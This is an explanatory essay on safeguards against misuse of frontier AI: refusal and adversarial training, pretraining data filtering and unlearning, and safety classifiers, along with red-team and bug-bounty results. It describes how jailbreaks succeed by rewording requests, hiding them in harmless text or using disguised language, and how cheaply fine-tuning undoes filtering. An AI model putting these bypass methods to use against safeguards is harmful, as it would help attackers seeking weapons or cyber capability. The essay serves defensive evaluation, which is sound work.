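# Why safeguards against misuse of frontier AI need stronger guarantees

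## What misuse safeguards do and what a guarantee would say

Large AI models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer for anyone with an account. The most capable ones, called frontier models, come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These models contain a lot of knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Most people who use this knowledge do so for study, medicine or protecting their own systems, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack or a break-in at a power company could use it too.

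A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a person from using an AI model to cause serious harm. Developers build safeguards mainly to prevent models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or serious cyberattacks. A model could also do damage without a malicious user, by taking actions nobody authorised. *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement OpenAI published before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, treats that as a separate danger with its own defences. Because misuse starts with a person who has a bad purpose, safeguards against it have to take into account who is asking and why, as well as the words of the request.

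### The path of a request

A biology student who wants to ask a chatbot why her bacterial cultures keep dying first needs an account, and that account partly determines what help she can get. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations with a beneficial use in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

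The student's question then goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. She may still get an answer after a block. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered queries on some topics instead of Fable. Anthropic said that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, an error known as a false positive, and that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

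If the question gets through, the model writes an answer shaped by its training. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text, which aims to keep the model from developing the ability to help with harmful requests. They can also teach the finished model to decline such requests. This refusal training leaves the ability in place and tries to stop people from drawing it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says that current safety training modifies surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. A classifier may also check the draft answer before the student sees it.

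Some safeguards act after a conversation has ended. A company can search stored conversations for signs of abuse that no single message reveals, and close the accounts involved. Others work through rules and institutions rather than on conversations. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five current practices. Data filtering and later training act on the model, while monitoring and access control act on its use. The fifth is testing before release, which GovAI counts as governance because companies use the results in deciding whether to release a model and on what conditions.

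Developers stack these layers because any one of them can fail, but a strong layer can also hide a weak one. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, found an example in autumn 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Versions with full safeguards still blocked every request, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the gap. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

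### Jailbreaks, dual use, uplift and open weights

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should have blocked. As a harmless example, a quiz app's chatbot might be instructed never to reveal an answer. A player who rewords a question until the chatbot reveals the answer has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain. In the quiz app, it would be one wording that works on nearly every question. The quiz company should worry far more about a universal jailbreak, because the player who finds it can post it online for others to use.

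Harmful requests are hard to block because they don't always look harmful. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum points out that training data on pathogens helps a model support vaccine development but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all such data would make the model much less useful to scientists and doctors.

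Not every answer on a dangerous subject adds to the danger. Uplift is how much further a model takes a person towards a harmful goal than the tools they already have. To take a harmless example, if a home cook's soufflé rises one time in five with a recipe book and a search engine, and three times in five when a chatbot helps as well, the uplift is 40 percentage points. A chatbot that only repeated the recipe book would provide no uplift.

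Everything on the student's path assumes the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A user who wants to misuse such a model can run it on a laptop with no internet connection and retrain it to stop refusing, without the developer ever knowing.

### From "not capable" to "safeguarded"

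*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes two ways to argue that a model is safe to release. A developer can show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument. Four of them then switched to the second for biological weapons: Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI with Grok 4 in August. Each said that its best model might substantially help extremists, and that its safeguards dealt with the risk.

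At first this was largely a precaution. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help with misuse. The companies could no longer rule out the danger, but they had not established it either. Stein-Perlman doubted that their earlier reports had ever ruled it out. Stein-Perlman also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their new safeguard claims, while Google DeepMind had given almost no detail and xAI had made dubious assertions.

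The statements of 2026 are firmer. In its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare expert talent needed for a novel one. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human involvement, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and then judged that they reduced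 the risk enough.

Company frameworks now include this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which a developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold and, if it does, applies safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safeguard failure is more serious once a model has crossed the threshold, because a jailbreak then gives the attacker the dangerous capability that the developer's tests found. Jailbreaks of earlier models, which knew little that was dangerous, embarrassed the developer but gave attackers little of use.

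### What the safeguards are holding back

The clearest recent evidence on cyberattacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

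AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route in and follows many of the practices that security professionals recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

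Several test conditions made the models' task easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Both are good reasons to doubt that a real company's network would be as easy to hack. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with the released product. For the argument about release, however, testing without safeguards is the right choice because it measures what the safeguards have to prevent. At $168 a run, the price of computing is too low to deter attackers.

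There is strong evidence that frontier models know a lot about biology, but the evidence on their practical ability is less settled. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. With the biology classifiers off, the model scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it too measures what the model can do without safeguards.

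AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measured uplift on a task closer to laboratory work than answering questions. Non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten would succeed with the internet alone, roughly one in three would succeed with a model.

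In a 2025 study by the research group Active Site, that year's models did not help novices in a laboratory as much as expected. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was a cause. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Better advice may still not be enough for a novice to succeed, but the 2025 result no longer gives much reassurance that the need for hands-on laboratory skill protects the public from misuse of current models.

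### The five parts of a guarantee

If safeguards carry the argument for release, then it matters what exactly a developer promises about them. A guarantee is a claim that states five things:

1. Who is stopped. A curious amateur, a trained virologist and a state laboratory are different opponents, and a safeguard that defeats the first may do nothing against the last.
2. From what. Blocking a complete weapon design is a narrower promise than blocking every piece of useful advice along the way.
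3. Up to what effort or probability. By late 2025 AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so a promise that nobody will ever get through is not credible, and the useful figure is how much work a break takes or how often an attempt succeeds.
4. For how long. Attackers go on learning after the test ends, and developers go on changing the model. The refusals that went missing from an early GPT-6.2 Astra had been present in its predecessors.
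5. On what evidence. This covers who did the testing, with what access, for how many hours, and against which version.

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard for two weeks and announces, "We found no jailbreak." The statement may be true, but it fills in only one of the five parts, the evidence, and that evidence is only that someone looked. The first part is blank because a reader cannot tell whether the testers were as skilled as the people the safeguard has to stop. The second is blank because some testers count any forbidden sentence as a jailbreak, while others count only a method that unlocks a whole domain. The statement also gives no effort or probability, since it omits the hours of attack and the number of attempts, and it does not cover next month.

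OpenAI's published figure for Astra is more specific. On the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, the model refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure has a subject (disallowed cyber assistance), a rate and a source, but it doesn't identify the attacker. Because it is a rate over a fixed set of test requests, it also doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to find a request that gets through. It covers only the model's refusals, not the classifiers and account checks.

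A complete guarantee might state, to use invented numbers, that a person without laboratory training, working alone for up to 200 hours, has less than a one in 100 chance of getting a workable protocol for any agent on a stated list. The guarantee would apply only to the current version of the model and lapse after six months. It would be based on trials in which outside testers with the same background and time limit attacked the full system. Outsiders can check such a claim and may find that it is false. Ideally, it would be part of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. Its specific terms also make it easy to see that it doesn't cover a trained virologist, a team of ten, or anyone who has stolen the weights.

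## Training the model: refusals and the removal of dangerous knowledge

A jailbreak can get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned. The guarantees a developer can make about the model itself therefore depend on whether training taught it to refuse or kept the dangerous knowledge out.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After pretraining, the model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Refusal training comes later. In its simplest form, developers collect example requests and pair the harmful ones with polite refusals and the harmless ones with proper answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make these responses more likely. The harmless examples are essential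 because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

The algorithm solves this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here x is a request, y is the preferred answer, D is the collection of examples, θ is the set of parameters, and E is the average over the examples. The quantity in brackets is the loss, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to give the preferred answer and grows as that becomes less likely. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, but that stage also improves an average.

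A high average refusal rate offers little protection against attackers, because they choose which requests to send. If a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests, an attacker only has to find the one it answers. This often takes little skill. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe asking o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two questions that sought the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, attribute the inconsistency to the training method, which teaches a model to judge the intent that a request implies. Attackers control the wording, so they can make a harmful request imply a harmless intent.

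### Training against attacks

Adversarial training tries to deal with the attacker's freedom of choice. The trainer picks a set of attacks, A, and optimises the model against the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a\in A} L_{\theta}(a(x),y)\right]$$

L is the loss, and a(x) is the request x after attack a has altered it. For each harmful request, the algorithm searches A for the attack that is most effective at drawing out a harmful answer, then adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses the altered request too. In practice, the search often changes the lists of numbers into which the model converts words, because a computer can explore small changes to numbers much faster than it can explore new sentences.

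The formula covers only the attacks in A and the requests in D. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that researchers have focused mostly on finding the worst alteration and neglected D, which covers only a small part of what people can write. As a result, a model may resist a computer-optimised attack but comply with a plain rewording of the same request.

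Hu and colleagues widened D with a text generator that takes a harmful answer and produces requests likely to lead to it. They generated 1,000 candidate requests for each type of harm, kept the 16 most effective of each, and trained on all 1,600. The resulting models were considerably more robust than those from earlier methods on a test with 100 harmful behaviours and several kinds of attack.

They also proved that the risk on real language differs from the risk in training by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest size the loss can take and ε measures how far the generator's requests differ, on average, from those in real language. If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. This bound is useful for comparing training methods, but a developer could not put it in a guarantee, because nobody knows ε for real language and the theorem concerns the average request, while an attacker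 looks for an unusual one.

Tests of adversarial training have a similar gap. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) evaluates its models on six published attacks and runs each jailbreak prompt five times. The results give a decent estimate of how well the models resist those six attacks, and perhaps close relatives, but not attacks that work differently. Attackers can also read the same papers to find out which attacks were tested.

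### Safe partial answers

Refusal training also teaches a model to either answer or decline each request, which works badly for dual-use questions. A student may need a general explanation of a process whose details would be dangerous. The developer must then either deny her the explanation or risk giving someone else the details.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which concentrates on whether the answer is safe. It builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written policy before it answers. Training examples come about in three steps:

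1. Developers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model that has the policy discards unsafe results.
3. Developers remove the policy from the request and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

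Under deliberative alignment, the model either complied or refused. Safe-completion training adds a middle option, a general answer that leaves out operational detail. When even that would be unsafe, the model declines, briefly explains why, and suggests something safer.

A stage of reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward, r = h × s, where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. To use invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2, and a safe overview 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that the policy permits. OpenAI also changed the policy, which used to prohibit anything resembling instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would materially lower the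 barrier to harm. If a user states a harmful purpose outright, the model should refuse even general information.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. When they compared two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on openly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. This is good evidence of how the method performs with ordinary users, but weaker evidence of how it performs against determined attackers, who are rare in ordinary traffic and would keep trying after the first safe answer.

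Other researchers want to keep refusals but make them more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes refusals less annoying for honest users, but it is not meant to make them harder to bypass.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons about policy might spot more disguised requests if it reasons for longer. Some experiments support this. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning notably improved small open models' resistance to instructions hidden in material they read and to attempts to extract information they should keep secret. But when attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Some attacks remained practical even when the reasoning was hidden.

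The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more the closer an attack's components are to what the model saw in training. Its experiments fit that pattern, since models that were already fairly robust gained a lot and weak ones gained less. If this is right, longer reasoning helps mainly where adversarial training has already prepared the model, and unfamiliar attacks remain the weak point. The models in these experiments were also less capable than today's frontier models, and hidden instructions are a different problem from a user who asks for help with a weapon. Longer reasoning is probably worth having, but nobody has shown how much extra work it would create for a skilled attacker.

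### Taking the knowledge out

All the methods described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead filter the pretraining data by running a classifier over the documents, dropping those it marks as dangerous and training the model from scratch on the rest.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), shows the finished model dangerous text and pushes its internal activity towards a random pattern, while keeping its activity on ordinary text steady. The model then does badly on the dangerous topic. Unlearning costs far less than a new pretraining run, but it seems to suppress knowledge more than erase it.

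Filtering and unlearning differ in how well they withstand fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it survives before the blocked ability returns. Attackers can fine-tune any model whose weights they hold, and a small amount of fine-tuning is also enough to remove refusals. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, 13 million tokens of biology text brought the model back to normal. After filtering, it took 85 to 92 million. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, whereas unlearning leaves much of the subject in the model to recover.

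### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The best-known test of filtering comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and AISI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only how they filtered the training text.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier could then assess whether the content of the others was dangerous. This pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training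 phase.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

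The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text like that removed by the filter, in about 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved during the attack but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

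Filtering failed when the dangerous text was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both protections was better protected than one with either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

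O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document may not need a model to read it. This is a fair point about simple factual questions, but it is less reassuring when a frontier model can search hundreds of papers, reconcile them and help with whatever goes wrong. Much of the uplift then comes from skills that no filter would remove.

The study has other limits. Its models were far weaker than commercial ones and were not trained to hold conversations. A model that scores badly on a knowledge test might still be useful to someone carrying out a long project.

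### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted information on all CBRN weapons and compared six ways of finding it, from simple word matching to a large language model with written instructions. The large model was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but scanning the whole training set with it would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller model that they had trained for the task. When they added the large model as a second check on the small one's choices, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

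The best filter lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology showed no significant loss, but the mathematics results were too noisy to show whether performance fell.

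Filtering removed only a third of the measured knowledge. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, so there was little for the test to detect. Chen and colleagues did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether the filtered model would resist tampering.

### Larger models and better filters

Much of the later work in 2026 studied scale, and the trends are encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while keeping biology. They filtered single tokens and short passages out of the training data, which keeps the useful rest of each document. At the largest size, their model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model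 trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made refusals easier to teach, even though a model that has never met a subject may not recognise it. After refusal training on medical questions, their best token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more harmless requests. The model trained on data filtered by document was poor at telling medical questions from harmless requests, and refused many of the harmless ones too.

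Errors in the filter are harder to fix. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Loosening the filter to keep more good science would let more dangerous text through. Shilov and colleagues instead reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject, steer what the model learns from labelled dangerous text into that part, and delete it after training. What the model learns from unlabelled dangerous documents tends to end up in the same part, so the deletion removes much of that too. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

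In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this idea with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run can then yield several models, each with different knowledge. When they withheld half the labels, ordinary filtering left the model about as good on the forbidden subjects as a normal model after 85% of its training. Removable modules lowered that figure to 60%, so the model still kept much of the knowledge. In a separate series of models with complete labels, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed more of the target knowledge as models grew.

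Tamper resistance looks much weaker in the latest work. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, for no more than about $80 in computing even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. They also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in Deep Ignorance for under $100. The actual cost may be higher, since O'Brien and colleagues' models had not fully recovered when their attack ended, but even several times $100 would be cheap. An attacker would likely have more trouble collecting the right text and knowing how to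 train a model on it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder for a model to relearn knowledge that had been filtered out of its training data. While pretraining on filtered text, they regularly added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million, roughly the length of a novel, after filtering alone.

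Twenty times more resistance is a real improvement, but both amounts of retraining are tiny next to the 305 million tokens that the models in Deep Ignorance withstood. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests used. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which takes general language skill as well as medical facts, while Deep Ignorance used factual questions. A developer who promises that a safeguard survives a certain amount of retraining therefore has to say how they tested whether the ability had returned.

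None of these 2026 studies used a model as large as those in Deep Ignorance, and frontier models are larger still, so it is unknown whether the trends continue at that scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that a model might piece together a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents, and that a filter may not be able to separate offensive hacking from defending systems because the two overlap heavily. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues tested held what a model learns from research papers on the subject, which is far from the skill of breaking into a network. That skill draws on general programming ability, which developers are unlikely to filter out.

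### Why Anthropic chose otherwise

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. Wei granted that the idea is unusually attractive, because if a model knew nothing about these weapons, neither a jailbreak nor the theft of its weights would matter much.

In Anthropic's work, however, filtering out narrowly weapons-related text had only a small effect on what models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that effective filtering would probably remove so much chemistry and biology that models would become far less useful to science. Wei also expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on memory. Anthropic had tried to address this with filtering too, but the filtering did not provide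 enough assurance. The company preferred safety classifiers, which it can update when a new attack appears. Wei did not rule out filtering for other threats where the dangerous material has little legitimate use.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that outsiders could not judge the account because Wei had not said how much harmless knowledge was lost for a given reduction in danger, how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, or whether it had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's own work, extra general biology had made up for most of the lost knowledge.

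O'Brien then suggested a way around the trade-off. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and offer it to nearly everyone, then train a copy further on the removed material and give only registered specialists access to it. Jailbreaking the public model would then expose much less dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, by contrast, have the same knowledge but different safeguards.

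On the evidence so far, Wei has the better argument about tools. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* shows the same weakness, and frontier models now search and read for themselves. Wei's claim about the harm to science is harder to assess, because Anthropic has not published figures for it. The two experiments described above found little or no harm to performance in general biology, but they used easier tests and weaker models, so they do not refute the claim. O'Brien's case is much stronger for open-weight models. Their developers cannot rely on a classifier, because users can leave it out, so even an imperfect filter is valuable.

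### What each method could guarantee

Refusal training changes whether a model helps with a request, so any guarantee based on it has to be about behaviour. A developer could state what share of requests in a described test set a given version refuses under a described set of attacks. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra is a claim of this kind. Extending it to new attacks would require evidence that the test attacks resemble what real attackers will try, which adversarial training does not provide. The claim also applies only to the version tested, and it gives no assurance once someone has the weights and can fine-tune them.

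Because filtering changes what a model is able to do, a developer might promise that the model cannot answer questions on a stated list of topics from memory, and that restoring the ability takes at least a certain amount of suitable text and computing. The amounts measured so far are small. Such a promise would cover every way of wording a request, and it would still hold if the weights were stolen. It could not cover a user who supplies the relevant documents or a model that can look them up. Those cases require safeguards that examine what a person is doing with the model.

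## Classifiers that check requests and answers

A safety classifier checks the text that passes between a user and a model, so it can catch a user who pastes in a dangerous paper and asks for help with it. But it checks every request, and nearly all requests are harmless, so most of its mistakes affect honest users.

### How developers build one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that Anthropic has developed since. It starts with a constitution, a written list of content the classifier should allow and content it should block. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. A constitution about chemical weapons also lists high-school chemistry and common medications as allowed, because otherwise the classifier would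 block far too many ordinary chemistry questions.

Developers turn the list into a working detector in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, along with answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks.
3. Developers add a pool of harmless requests and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection, so that it gives each new text a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
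4. They choose a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. In a hypothetical example, ten requests in every million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. For every million requests, it would block nine or ten dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless requests but let more dangerous ones through.

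The first design used two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop the answer mid-sentence.

### The first generation

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to make it answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got it to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

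An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons information, was much more practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a statistically insignificant change, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to break it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. Then four participants got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration made the attackers' work easier in two ways. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a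 real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Those are fair points, but the demonstration still showed that a crowd could find a universal jailbreak in days.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a flaw in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. Attackers could get past the first by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, and past the second by having the model answer in disguised language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This makes disguised language much easier to detect, because the classifier also has the text that set up the disguise.

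Disguises also give the attacker less accurate answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two disguises worrying because it suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair, because a larger model had to read the answers. To reduce the cost, the researchers built a cascade in which a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier could flag too much, because a flag led only to a second check.

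### Probes that read the model's activations

The final design replaced the small classifier with something cheaper still. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t, w for a list of weights learned from labelled exchanges, and b for a constant. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A single odd token can produce a high score, so when Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe, they averaged over 16 tokens at a time.

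A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

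In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, counting a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

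| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

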